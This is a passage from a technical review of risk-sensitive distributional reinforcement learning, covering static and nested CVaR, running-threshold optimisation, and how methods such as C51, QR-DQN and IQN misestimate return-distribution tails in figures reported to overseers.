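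$$\text{Static:}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R_0 + \gamma R_1) \qquad\qquad \text{Nested:}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(R_0 + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R_1 \mid X_1)\big)$$

The inner CVaR in the nested version depends on $X_1$, the state the system has reached by then. In 2010, Ruszczyński proposed a general class of nested measures that are time-consistent and have Bellman equations. For these measures, some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

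However, a nested figure is hard to interpret. For the robot that squeezes past, the nested 10% CVaR at the start is −100, the worst 10% of the worst 10%. After five such branches, the figure could describe one run in 100,000. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, point out that nested CVaR can be too optimistic as well as too cautious. Suppose the robot takes a detour 10% of the time, for a return of 0, and otherwise takes a main road, where it returns 100 with probability 99% and crashes with probability 1%, for a return of −100. The 10% CVaR on the main road is 80, which is better than the detour, so the nested figure for the whole task is 0 and does not reflect the crash. The static 10% CVaR is (0.009 × (−100) + 0.091 × 0) / 0.1 = −9.

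Static CVaR is easier to interpret than nested CVaR, as *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) also notes. In a report to an overseer, that probably matters more than the mathematical convenience of nested CVaR.

The drawback of static CVaR is that the best policy may have to depend on what happened earlier in the task. Static CVaR can also ignore how much good runs earn. If the robot earned 1 on a clear road instead of 10, its static 10% CVaR would still be −10, so training on that figure alone would not favor earning the 10.

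### Adding a running threshold to the state

In 2011 Bäuerle and Ott showed how to optimise static CVaR by dynamic programming. Their method rests on Rockafellar and Uryasev's reserve formula from the previous section. For returns, the reserve becomes a target $s$, and the penalty falls on $\max(s - Z, 0)$, the gap by which a run misses the target. Lim and Malik describe the procedure roughly as follows:

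1. Fix a target $s$. The best policy for this target is the one with the smallest average gap, and an average is something dynamic programming can handle.
2. Update the target after every reward. If the system has just earned $r$, the rest of the run must bring in $(s - r)/\gamma$ to meet the target, so this becomes the new threshold.
3. Treat the state and the running threshold together as an enlarged state. The pair contains everything about the past that matters, so the system can choose its action from the pair alone.
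4. Set the starting target to the VaR of the new policy's return, and repeat from the first step until nothing changes.

The robot's 10% VaR at the start is 0. With that as the target, squeezing past has an average gap of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and turning back has a gap of 20. The robot squeezes past, as planned, because using the target from the start means it still applies the original criterion at the obstacle.

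The threshold also makes the robot's behaviour depend on what it has already earned. Suppose that in a longer task the starting target is again 0, but one robot has earned 30 by the time it meets the obstacle. Its threshold is now −30. Turning back meets the target with certainty, while squeezing past leaves an average gap of 0.1 × 70 = 7, so this robot turns back. An overseer who sees only the road would see two identical robots respond differently to the same kind of obstacle. Showing the threshold next to the tail figure would at least explain the difference.

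### A shortcut that fails

The running threshold can take any value over a wide range, which makes the calculation expensive. Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015 to track the tail level instead, since it always lies between 0 and 1. They started from an identity for a fixed policy:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\xi} \sum_{x'} p(x')\,\xi(x')\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\,\xi(x')}(Z \mid x')$$

The opponent from the previous section now alters the probabilities one step at a time. The opponent multiplies the probability of each next state $x'$ by a factor $\xi(x')$ of at most $1/\alpha$, and the tail level in that state becomes $\alpha\,\xi(x')$. In the robot's task, the opponent multiplies the probability of a blocked road by 10, so the tail level there rises from 10% to 100%. CVaR at the 100% level is the mean, so the mean is the right figure at the obstacle.

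To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues' method picks the best action separately for each state and tail level. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this can give a wrong answer, however finely the tail levels are divided. In their counterexample, a system starts in one of two states with equal probability. In state 1 it can take a gamble that returns −50 with 40% probability and 100 with 60% probability, or a safe action that returns 0. In state 2 it always gets 10. The true 50% CVaR is −14 with the gamble and 0 with the safe action, so the best attainable figure is 0, but Chow and colleagues' method gives 4.

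The error arises because the calculation picks the action in state 1 after the opponent has set the weights. If the safe action were fixed, the opponent would put all the weight on state 1, for a value of 0. But that raises the tail level in state 1 to 100%, and at that level the calculation switches to the gamble, which has a mean of 40. The opponent therefore does best with a weight of 0.6 on state 1. At that weight, both actions in state 1 are worth 0, and the total is 0.4 × 10 = 4. A real system has to settle on one way of acting in state 1, and the opponent can then choose the worst weights for it.

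Several later papers relied on the method, and Hau and colleagues list work on motion planning for automated vehicles among the affected applications. Godbout and Durand (2025) proved in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that the reported value is never below the policy's true CVaR. Any error therefore makes the system look safer than it is, which is worse for an overseer than an error that makes it look riskier.

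Godbout and Durand also showed that one policy cannot, in general, serve every starting tail level, although the hope that it could had made the method attractive. In one small task, starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all lead to the same state with a running level of 50%, but the best action there differs between them. A rule based only on the state and the running level therefore cannot choose correctly for all three. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level that matters.

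The identity still holds for a fixed policy that depends only on the current state. A display could therefore use it to compute the tail level in the current state that corresponds to the one the overseer approved at the start. In *Beyond CVaR*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) use a similar decomposition, along with the return distribution, to interpret policies they train on static spectral measures.

### What goes wrong in distributional agents

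A common shortcut with learned return distributions is to take, in each state, the action whose distribution has the highest CVaR. Lim and Malik proved that this rule can miss both the static and the nested optimum.

One of their examples, with numbers filled in, is a task that ends at once with a return of 1 in 80% of runs. In the other 20%, the system must choose between a certain return of 0.01 and a gamble that returns 0 with probability 20% and 1 otherwise. At that point the gamble has a 10% CVaR of 0, so a system following the rule takes the 0.01. Measured from the start of the task, this policy has a 10% CVaR of 0.01. If the system always gambled instead, only 4% of runs would return 0, and the 10% CVaR would be 0.6.

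The correction adds the running threshold to the distributional agent. The agent initially sets the threshold to the VaR of its chosen action, updates it after every reward, and picks the action whose learned return distribution falls below the threshold by the least on average. In the example, the threshold is 1. The gamble falls short by 0.2 on average and the certain reward of 0.01 falls short by 0.99, so the agent gambles.

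The correction needs only one distribution for each state and action, while a full solution would also need a separate one for each threshold. Lim and Malik prove that the correction recovers the best policy if that policy is unique and depends only on the current state, and if the agent has learned its return distributions correctly. It is an open question whether training reaches those distributions, although agents using the correction did better in Lim and Malik's tests than agents using the usual rule.

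### What dynamic programming can optimise exactly

Marthe and colleagues proved that, in tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, dynamic programming without extra information in the state can exactly optimise only the mean and the exponential utilities. This limit holds even when the system knows the full return distribution.

Distributions do help to evaluate a fixed policy. If the computer stores each one as $N$ quantiles, Marthe and colleagues bound the error in the CVaR by

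$$\frac{H^2\,\Delta_R}{2N\alpha}$$

for a task of $H$ steps whose rewards span a range of $\Delta_R$. With 70 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, 1,000 quantiles and a 10% tail level, the bound is 24.5, on returns that can only run from 0 to 70. The actual errors in their simulation were smaller by a constant factor, but they too grew with the square of the number of steps. This bound assumes that the computer knows the task's probabilities exactly, so a system that learns from samples has further errors to contend with.

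Adding past rewards to the state allows more objectives to be optimised. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) add a "stock" of past rewards, which is the running threshold with its sign reversed. Their methods can maximise CVaR, given a suitable starting stock, and can also keep returns near a chosen value. In the Atari game Pong, a single trained agent could aim for different final scores depending on its starting stock.

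### New Bellman equations for CVaR

In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) set out to remove a practical weakness of the running-threshold method. The method gives the system no reward until the end of the task, when the gap becomes known. If the task has no end, the equation reduces to setting the value now equal to the discounted average value one step later. Zero everywhere satisfies that equation, so a learner that starts from zeros would learn nothing.

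Muni and colleagues pay out the gap in instalments. With a running threshold $s$, a reward $r$ earns the system

$$\tilde r = \max(s, 0) - \max(s - r,\, 0)$$

which is the amount by which the reward shrinks the gap. If the system still needs 10, a reward of 4 counts as 4 and a reward of 15 counts as 10. If it is 5 ahead of its target, a loss of 8 counts as a loss of 3. The new equation has exactly one bounded solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any bounded starting point.

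They round the threshold to a grid to make the calculation. Rounding down and rounding up give a lower and an upper bound on the best attainable CVaR, which helps anyone who has to vouch for the figure. The guarantee is loose, though. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 5% tail level, each bound may be off by up to 1,980 times the grid spacing. In their small gridworld, the two bounds moved closer together as the grid became finer, but they have not yet tried the method with neural networks.

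One run of their algorithm covers every starting tail level. This doesn't contradict Godbout and Durand, because the threshold carries different information from the tail level. Once the system has a record of how much return is still needed, the starting tail level no longer matters.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar name for a different measure. Their long-run CVaR is the CVaR of a single period's cost in a system that runs indefinitely, once the system has settled down. They note that it cannot distinguish isolated bad periods from clusters. Suppose two machines each have bad days 5% of the time, and each bad day costs 100. The first machine's bad days occur independently, while the second's fill one ten-day period in every twenty. The 5% CVaR of a day's cost is 100 for both machines, but the 5% CVaR of the total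 cost over a ten-day period is about 225 for the first and 1,000 for the second.

### What a report has to name

A tail figure therefore needs labels for the policy, starting point, horizon and tail level. At the obstacle, a usable report might read, "If the robot squeezes past, the worst 10% of outcomes from here to the end of the delivery average −100. These outcomes make up 1% of all deliveries."

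Reporting a risk figure without its horizon can make a system seem to become safer over time. Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of failing in each hour of a ten-hour shift, and a failure causes a loss of 100 and ends the shift. At the start, the chance of a failure is 9.6% and the 5% CVaR is −100. In the last hour, the 5% CVaR is −20. The hourly risk is the same, and the CVaR has improved only because less of the shift remains.

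The tail level can also change the policy. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Choi, Dance and colleagues, 2021) describes a navigation robot whose caution the user can adjust while it runs, for example to let it through a narrow passage. Both the policy and the network that predicts returns take the tail level as an input. An operator who turns the setting from 50% to 10% therefore sees the return distribution of a robot that drives differently, and could mistake it for a view further into the tail of the original distribution. To compare tail levels fairly, the operator would have to hold the driving policy fixed and change only the summary.

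Human intervention also changes the policy, so it affects the risk figure at the start of the task as well as at takeover. If an overseer takes control at every blocked road and gets a return of −20, the 10% CVaR at the start is −20. The robot's own figure of −10 is wrong because it assumes no takeover. If the overseer is skilled enough to get −5, the correct figure is −5. Developers need runs that include takeovers to estimate it. A robot that uses a running threshold also needs to count whatever the human earned or lost while in control, or it will resume with an outdated target.

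## Theory: how return distributions are learned and where their tails go wrong

The calculations so far assumed a known return distribution. A working system has to learn it from experience, and the common learning methods lose or distort parts of the tail in ways an overseer could not guess from the final figure.

### The distributional Bellman equation

The returns that can follow one state depend on the returns that can follow the next. Bellemare and colleagues express this as

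$$Z(x,a) \overset{D}{=} R + \gamma Z(X',A')$$

Here $x$ and $a$ are the current state and action, $R$ is the reward, $X'$ is the next state and $A'$ is the action the policy takes there. The $D$ means the two sides have the same distribution. The right-hand side is the distribution we get by multiplying each possible return from the next state by the discount factor, adding the reward, and weighting the result by its probability.

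The delivery robot in the previous section squeezes past an obstacle on 10% of its trips and crashes in 10% of those attempts. Suppose leaving the depot gives a reward of −1 for the fuel used, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Return from the next state | Probability | Return from the depot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 |
| 0 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1 |
| −100 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | −1 + 0.9 × (−100) = −91 |

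A learning system works without these probabilities. It makes a trip, observes one reward and one next state, and moves its prediction for the depot slightly towards the distribution that transition implies. After a trip with a blocked road, the target is −1 with probability 90% and −91 with probability 10%. Over many trips, the targets average out to the table above.

This is called bootstrapping because the target is itself a prediction. It can help with rare events, because the robot learns about blocked roads on every route it drives and can predict a crash from the depot without having crashed on this route. It also passes errors backwards, so if the prediction at the obstacle leaves out the crash, the prediction at the depot will too.

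A computer cannot store an arbitrary return distribution, so each method keeps a simplified description and approximates every new target in that form. Most errors in the tails come from this approximation.

### C51: fixed returns, adjustable probabilities

Bellemare and colleagues' method, C51, allows only 51 possible returns, evenly spaced from −10 to 10, and trains a neural network to give each one a probability. The targets rarely land on these values. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a return of 4 becomes 4.6, which lies halfway between the permitted values 4.4 and 4.8. C51 therefore gives half of its probability to each. It then adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss

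$$-\sum_{i=1}^{51} m_i \log p_i(x,a)$$

where $m_i$ is the target probability of the $i$-th return and $p_i$ is the predicted one. The loss is lowest when the two agree.

Splitting a return between neighbouring values keeps the mean but adds spread, which accumulates because every update repeats the split. With a discount factor of 0.99, the standard deviation can reach about 1.4 even in a game with no randomness. For a normal distribution with that standard deviation, the 5% CVaR is about 2.9 below the mean, so an overseer would see a tail risk that does not exist.

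### QR-DQN: fixed probabilities, adjustable returns

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) reverses this arrangement by fixing the probabilities and learning the returns. Its method, QR-DQN, builds on DQN, an earlier Atari agent that learns only mean returns. QR-DQN describes a distribution by $N$ returns $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$, each with probability $1/N$. The $i$-th return should settle at the quantile with level $\tau_i = (2i-1)/(2N)$, the middle of its share of the probability. With ten returns, the levels are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%.

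The loss compares every current estimate with every target:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \rho_{\tau_i}\big(r + \gamma\theta_j(x',a^*) - \theta_i(x,a)\big), \qquad \rho_\tau(u) = \begin{cases}\tau u & u \ge 0\\ (\tau - 1)u & u < 0\end{cases}$$

Here $a^*$ is the next action with the highest mean return, and $\rho_\tau$ is the same lopsided penalty that makes VaR easy to score. At the 5% level, a target above the estimate pulls it up with weight 0.05, and a target below pulls it down with weight 0.95. These pulls balance when 5% of the targets lie below the estimate.

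Dabney and colleagues got their best Atari scores with the quantile Huber loss, a smoothed version of the quantile loss that squares errors smaller than 1. Smoothing raised the median score from 199% to 211% of a human baseline, but it made the learned quantiles less accurate, because squared errors pull the estimates towards the mean. For example, suppose the return is −1 in 10% of runs and 0 in the rest. The true 5% quantile is −1, but the smoothed loss is lowest at about −0.68.

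### IQN: any quantile on request

Implicit quantile networks remove the fixed list of levels. In the version that Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, describe, the level $\tau$ is an input to the network, and the output $Z_\tau(x,a)$ is the return at that level. Each update draws $N$ levels $\tau_i$ for the estimates and $N'$ levels $\tau'_j$ for the targets at random between 0 and 1:

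$$\frac{1}{N'}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N'} \rho^{\kappa}_{\tau_i}\big(r + \gamma Z_{\tau'_j}(x',a^*) - Z_{\tau_i}(x,a)\big)$$

The $\kappa$ marks the smoothed penalty. To get the 10% CVaR, the system draws levels between 0 and 10% and averages the outputs.

An overseer can request the 0.1% quantile as easily as the median, but the network returns a value whether or not it learned anything about that level in training. Eight levels per update were enough for most of the gain in long-term scores, but with only eight, fewer than one update in 100 includes any level below 0.1%. Estimates there are therefore largely extrapolated from higher levels. Sampling adds another error when the agent judges an action. The agent averages 32 draws, and for a 10% CVaR there is a 72% chance that none of them reaches the worst 0.1% of outcomes.

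QR-DQN and IQN do not force their quantiles into order, so the predicted 1% quantile can be higher than the predicted 5% quantile. Researchers have since built versions that rule this out.

### What is proved for a fixed policy

Convergence proofs use several measures of the distance between two distributions. The most informative one for CVaR is the Wasserstein distance, the average gap between their returns at the same quantile level:

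$$W_1(Z, Z') = \int_0^1 \big|\mathrm{VaR}_u(Z) - \mathrm{VaR}_u(Z')\big|\,du$$

Since CVaR averages the same quantiles up to level $\alpha$, the Wasserstein distance also limits the error in CVaR:

$$\big|\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z')\big| \le \frac{W_1(Z,Z')}{\alpha}$$

The division by $\alpha$ can turn a small Wasserstein error into a large CVaR error. A prediction that omits a 1-in-1,000 disaster with a loss of 100 is off by only 0.1 in Wasserstein distance, but its 5% CVaR is off by 2 and its 0.1% CVaR is off by 100. A theorem can therefore guarantee a close approximation of the distribution while leaving the far tail almost unconstrained.

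Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy and exact updates, each application of the Bellman equation multiplies the Wasserstein distance to the true return distributions by at most the discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, about 69 updates are enough to halve that distance. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) then proved in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that categorical methods such as C51 converge when they learn from sampled transitions.

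Quantile learning took longer to analyse because its updates are nonlinear and may have several resting points. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, proved that a version with a separate table entry for each state converges with probability 1, even if the rewards have infinite variance. In general, though, its limit is not the true distribution. If the returns can range from $V_{\min}$ to $V_{\max}$, the Wasserstein distance between the two is at most

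$$\frac{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}{2N(1-\gamma)}$$

With rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and 200 quantiles, the bound is 50, on returns that range from −100 to 100. If everything becomes predictable after ten steps, the bound falls to 4.8. Rowland and colleagues suggest preferring quantiles to C51's fixed grid when a task is mostly deterministic.

They also give an example with two states, one that pays 2 and one that pays −1, and a discount factor of 0.9. A learner with two quantiles puts half the probability on a return of 20. The system would earn 20 only if it stayed in the state that pays 2 forever, which has probability zero. This happens because the upper quantile bootstraps from itself, and a prediction of 20 satisfies 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20. With 100 quantiles, one is still at 20 but the rest fit well. Reversing the sign of every reward would put the false outcome at the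 bottom of the distribution, where an overseer would read it as the worst case.

### Instability while the policy improves

These guarantees hold only for a fixed policy, but C51, QR-DQN and IQN all change the policy as they learn. Bellemare and colleagues proved that in this setting the mean return still converges quickly, but the return distribution may not converge.

In their counterexample, one state always leads to a choice between two actions. One action returns 0, and the other returns 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 0, so if the tie-breaking rule depends on the current prediction, the system can keep switching between them forever. An overseer watching the earlier state would see the 50% CVaR alternate between 0 and −1 while the mean stays at 0. Exact ties are rare in practice, but a small estimation error can also flip the choice between actions with nearly equal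 means and very different tails, and such pairs are not rare.

The sensible remedy is to freeze the policy after training and learn its return distribution afresh. *Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2024) describes the same two stages, first finding a good policy and then evaluating it. Convergence is certain only when the policy is fixed, so a developer who reports a distribution straight from the training run loses that guarantee.

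### How much data the theory asks for

Zhang and colleagues also worked out how many samples it takes to learn a fixed policy's return distributions, for tasks with finitely many states. They assume a simulator that can draw a next state from any state and action on request. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a Wasserstein error of $\varepsilon$ requires about

$$\frac{|S||A|}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}$$

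samples, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this by 10,000. Getting a CVaR to a fixed accuracy through the inequality above means shrinking $\varepsilon$ along with $\alpha$, so moving from the 10% to the 1% level multiplies the samples by another 100. These are sufficient amounts, and an easy task may need far fewer.

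The same paper constructs confidence intervals for any quantity that varies smoothly enough with the distribution. This should include CVaR when the VaR is unique. An overseer could then see "5% CVaR between −14 and −6" instead of only "−10". The width of the interval would show model uncertainty separately from the outcome randomness reflected in the CVaR itself.

More samples reduce the error from limited data but not the error from the representation. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2024) separates these two errors and proves that a categorical method needs close to the smallest possible number of samples. However many samples it uses, a method whose grid ends at −10 cannot represent returns below −10.

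The first such results for quantile methods date from the summer of 2026. Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, show that with $N$ quantiles and $n$ samples per state and action, the largest error in any quantile is proportional to $\sqrt{N/n}$. Doubling the number of quantiles therefore requires twice as much data for the same accuracy. They also derive confidence intervals, which rely on the estimation errors following a bell curve. Their bound on the departure from a bell curve is proportional to $N^{13/4}n^{-1/4}$, so even with ten quantiles, ignoring constants, it is uninformative until $n$ exceeds 10 trillion. The intervals held up in the paper's simulations and could hold up elsewhere with far less data, but nobody has proved that they do.

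Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the step-by-step learning rule in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*. With a constant step size, the influence of the starting values fades, but the estimates keep fluctuating in proportion to the square root of the step size. Cutting the step size to a quarter therefore halves the fluctuations but slows learning. Estimates of extreme quantiles are pulled more weakly towards their correct values, although their updates are also less noisy.

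Rare disasters can pull a learned tail estimate down very slowly. Suppose a table-based learner has 200 quantiles and a step size of 0.1, and the return is −100 in the 1% of runs that end in disaster and 0 in the rest. The lowest quantile has level 0.25%, so its correct value is −100. Starting from 0, the estimate falls by about 0.1 after each disaster and rises by 0.00025 after each ordinary run. It falls by a net 0.075 per 100 runs, so it needs about 133,000 runs, including about 1,300 disasters, to reach −100. Each disaster lowers the estimate by the same amount whether the return is −100 or −100,000.

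The proof by Cheng, Li and colleagues also assumes that rewards vary smoothly and can take any value in their range. This excludes a reward that is nearly always 0 and occasionally −100, the kind that matters most to a safety overseer.

### Disasters that the representation cannot hold

C51 moves any return beyond its grid to the nearest end, much like the capped losses in the first section. Policy B's 5% CVaR is then estimated as 6 instead of −9. Bootstrapping makes the error worse in earlier states. If the system earns 5 just before it reaches this point, the disaster should give a return of −84 from the earlier state, but C51 calculates it from the shortened loss and gets −5. Developers can widen the grid, but spacing its values farther apart adds false spread to the learned distribution. With 51 values from −100 to 100, that spread can reach a standard deviation of 14.

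Quantile methods have no such limits on size but can lose rare events altogether. With 51 quantiles, the lowest has a level of 1/102, or just under 1%. A 1-in-1,000 disaster falls below that level and vanishes, and it would take more than 500 quantiles to include it. Near the threshold the results are erratic. These are the 5% CVaRs for Policy B, whose disaster has a probability of 1%, when each representation fits the true distribution as well as it can:

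| Quantiles | Probability given to −89 | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0% | 11 |
| 51 | 1.96% | −28 |
| 200 | 1% | −9 |
| True distribution | 1% | −9 |

Rounding at every step can erase a disaster that is common over the whole task. Suppose a machine has a 0.2% chance of failing at each of 100 steps, and a failure gives a reward of -100 and ends the run. The chance of failure over the run is 18%. At the last step, the 0.2% chance is below the lowest of 200 quantile levels, 0.25%, so with the unsmoothed loss every quantile settles at 0. One step earlier, the targets combine a 0.2% chance of immediate failure with the zeros learned for the last step, so every quantile settles at 0 again. This repeats back to the first step, so the learned distribution shows no risk of failure, and training on more data doesn't correct it.

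A grid like C51's would keep the 18%, provided it extended to −100, and so would quantiles fitted directly to complete runs, without bootstrapping. The mean also provides an easy check. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) notes that ordinary mean-based learning has no error of this kind once it converges. In the example, it would give −18, while the quantiles would average 0, so a developer who compared the two would know that something was missing.

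Reward clipping can also remove information about severity before learning starts. DQN clips every reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same settings work across Atari games with very different scores, and C51 and QR-DQN follow its training procedure. If a scratch gives a reward of −1 and a crash gives −100, clipping would make both −1, and a run with three scratches would look worse than a run with one crash. An overseer needs a distribution learned from unclipped rewards, even if the policy was trained on clipped ones.

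### Disasters that the data do not contain

Being able to represent a rare disaster doesn't help if the disaster never occurred in the observed runs. A 1-in-1,000 event has a 37% chance of never occurring in 1,000 independent runs, the same as the chance that Policy B's disaster never occurs in 100 runs.

A clean record does limit how likely failure can be. If the failure probability is $p$, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately

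$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

which is a 95% upper bound. After 1,000 clean runs, the failure probability could still be 0.3%, and it takes about 3,000 clean runs to bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000. The runs must be independent, with the same policy and the same conditions as in later use.

Turning this bound into a bound on CVaR requires knowing the worst possible return. Suppose all 1,000 runs returned 11. If the worst possible return is −89, the 5% CVaR could be as low as 11 − 0.003 × 100 / 0.05 = 5. If the worst possible return is −9,989, the CVaR could be as low as −589. The runs are the same in both cases, so the worst return has to come from an engineer or an accident record. Researchers have also tried extrapolating from moderately bad outcomes (extreme value methods) and adding a margin based on past errors (conformal prediction).

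Bootstrapping can loosen the limit when a disaster requires several less unusual events in a row. The delivery robot crashes on 1% of trips from the depot, so 1,000 trips contain about ten crashes. If it has also met 900 blocked roads on other routes and crashed at about 90 of them, it has seen about 100 crashes in all. The extra data help only if blocked roads elsewhere are like the ones near the depot.

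### Why small tail levels are hard to estimate

Even when disasters do appear in the data, a smaller tail level leaves fewer runs to average. With $n$ complete runs, only about $n\alpha$ of them fall into the worst fraction. If the VaR is unique and $n$ is large, the typical error of the estimated CVaR is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2 + (1-\alpha)\,(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha)^2}{n\alpha}}$$

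where $s^2$ is the variance within the worst fraction. The second term in the numerator reflects uncertainty about where the worst fraction begins. The table compares Policy B with a bell curve that has the same mean and standard deviation, for 1,000 runs each.

| Quantity | Typical error, bell curve | Typical error, Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 10% CVaR | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 5% CVaR | 0.8 | 6.3 |
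| 1% CVaR | 1.4 | 21 |

For the bell curve, the error grows roughly with the square root of $1/\alpha$, because the worst outcomes are fairly similar to each other. For Policy B it grows much faster, because the estimate depends on how many disasters happened to occur. With seven disasters in 1,000 runs instead of the expected ten, the estimated 5% CVaR is −3, and with thirteen it is −15. The formula doesn't apply to Policy B at the 1% level, where the VaR is not unique, so the 21 comes from the binomial distribution. At that level the estimate can never be worse than the true −89, so every error makes the policy look safer than it is.

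An overseer who wanted Policy B's 5% CVaR to within about 1 would need around 40,000 runs. For the mean, 100 runs would do.

### Network error that looks like risk

Limited data can also make the tail look too bad. Suppose Policy A always returns 10, but each of the network's 200 predicted quantiles has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. The quantiles then look like a bell curve around 10, with a 5% CVaR of about 6. An overseer would mistake this model uncertainty for randomness in the outcomes.

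To address this problem, Clements and colleagues proposed in 2019 to measure outcome randomness by the covariance between the quantiles of two networks, since independent errors cancel out and leave the real spread. For Policy A, the covariance would be close to zero. Like the disagreement measure in the first section, this measure fails when both networks make the same mistake.

Some of the spread in a learned return distribution comes from what the agent cannot observe. In the game Pong, the exact timing of a reward depends on internal registers that the agent does not see. Bellemare and colleagues found two peaks in the agent's predicted distribution, one for a reward still to come and one for a reward already received. The first peak remained even after the point had been scored, because the agent's state doesn't include past rewards. A human overseer could tell from the scoreboard which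 peak to ignore. Similarly, if a factory operator has a sensor reading that a robot lacks, the operator should put less trust in the tail of the robot's predicted distribution.

### Data from another policy

Many systems learn from records of actions chosen by something other than the new policy, such as human drivers or an older version of the software. Bootstrapping can handle this in principle, because the target uses the next action that the new policy would choose. But if the records never show that action in that state, the network's prediction of what follows is a guess. Careful drivers rarely brake too late, so their records contain little about what happens when a policy does.

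The main alternative is importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy is more likely to produce. Zhang and colleagues point out that its errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Suppose the old policy chose randomly between two actions at each of 20 steps, while the new one always takes the first. Only about one recorded run in a million matches the new policy throughout, and that run gets a weight of about a million. Estimating a 1% tail this way would take hundreds of millions of runs.

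A milder mismatch occurs in ordinary training. The Atari agents occasionally take a random action to explore, but their targets are computed as if the next action were the best one. With a 1% chance of a random action at each step, 63% of 100-step runs contain at least one. The returns from training runs therefore have a different tail from the one the network is trained to predict, and a developer who compares the two may find a disagreement even if the network is accurate.

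### Optimising against an estimated tail

All these errors become more dangerous once a system uses the estimate to choose its policy. Suppose a developer has ten policies identical to Policy B, tests each one 1,000 times, and picks the one with the best estimated 5% CVaR. The winner will have had about five or six disasters by luck, so its estimated CVaR will be about 0, even though its true CVaR is −9.

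Disasters missing from the data have the same effect. If each of ten actions carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of disaster and the system has tried each one 1,000 times, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them has never produced a disaster. A cautious policy will prefer that action because the disaster is missing from its data. Training repeats this selection in every state, and bootstrapping carries the optimistic estimate back to earlier states. The mean has the same bias, and Dabney, Rowland and colleagues expected QR-DQN to overestimate returns much as DQN does. The bias is larger in the tail because tail estimates are noisier.

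Collecting more data for the chosen policy fixes much of this, as long as the new runs were not used to choose it. In the example, another 1,000 runs of the winner would give an estimate that is off by about 6 in either direction, with no bias in the policy's favor. An overseer should ask whether a reported tail comes from the runs used for training or from new ones.

### Why high scores are no evidence of a sound tail

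Distributional methods became popular because agents trained with them play well. In Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues' comparison on 57 Atari games, the median score was 79% of the human baseline for DQN, 178% for C51, 193% for QR-DQN and 218% for IQN. These scores measure how well the agents play, so they don't show that the learned distributions improved in the same order.

However, these agents choose the action with the highest mean return. Replacing every predicted distribution with another that has the same mean would not change how they play or what they score. The rest of the distribution affects the score only through training, where having more to predict may help the network learn.

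Bellemare and colleagues provided the clearest evidence for this with a version of C51 that permits only two returns, −10 and 10. It misrepresents almost every return distribution. For example, it would predict a 50% chance of −10 for a policy that always returns 0. Yet it outscored DQN in three of the five games they tested.

High scores from a cautious policy don't show that its estimate of the tail is accurate either. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues trained IQN agents to maximise risk-averse measures, including the 10% CVaR, on six games. In two of them, these agents earned clearly higher average scores than the ordinary version. The researchers leave the reason open but suggest that caution may keep the agent alive longer, which would work even with a crude estimate of the tail.

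Direct comparisons with simulated returns are more informative, and the early ones gave mixed results. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues tested a table-based quantile learner with 32 quantiles in a small gridworld where about one move in ten went in a random direction. The learned distribution moved steadily closer to the returns of 1,000 rollouts. However, the only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, so returns varied only with arrival time, and the test could not show whether the learner would miss a disaster. Nguyen-Tang (2021), in *On Practical Reinforcement Learning*, used chains of up to 15 states and compared the learned and simulated distributions by their mean and higher moments, which are sensitive to extreme returns. The quantile method matched the simulations much less well than Nguyen-Tang's own method, which adjusts a set of sample returns until they resemble the target distribution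 as a whole. Prasad's 2026 audit refuted many of the risk differences that trained agents implied, which suggests that the problem persists in larger networks.

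## Simulator experiments: learned distributions compared with simulated outcomes

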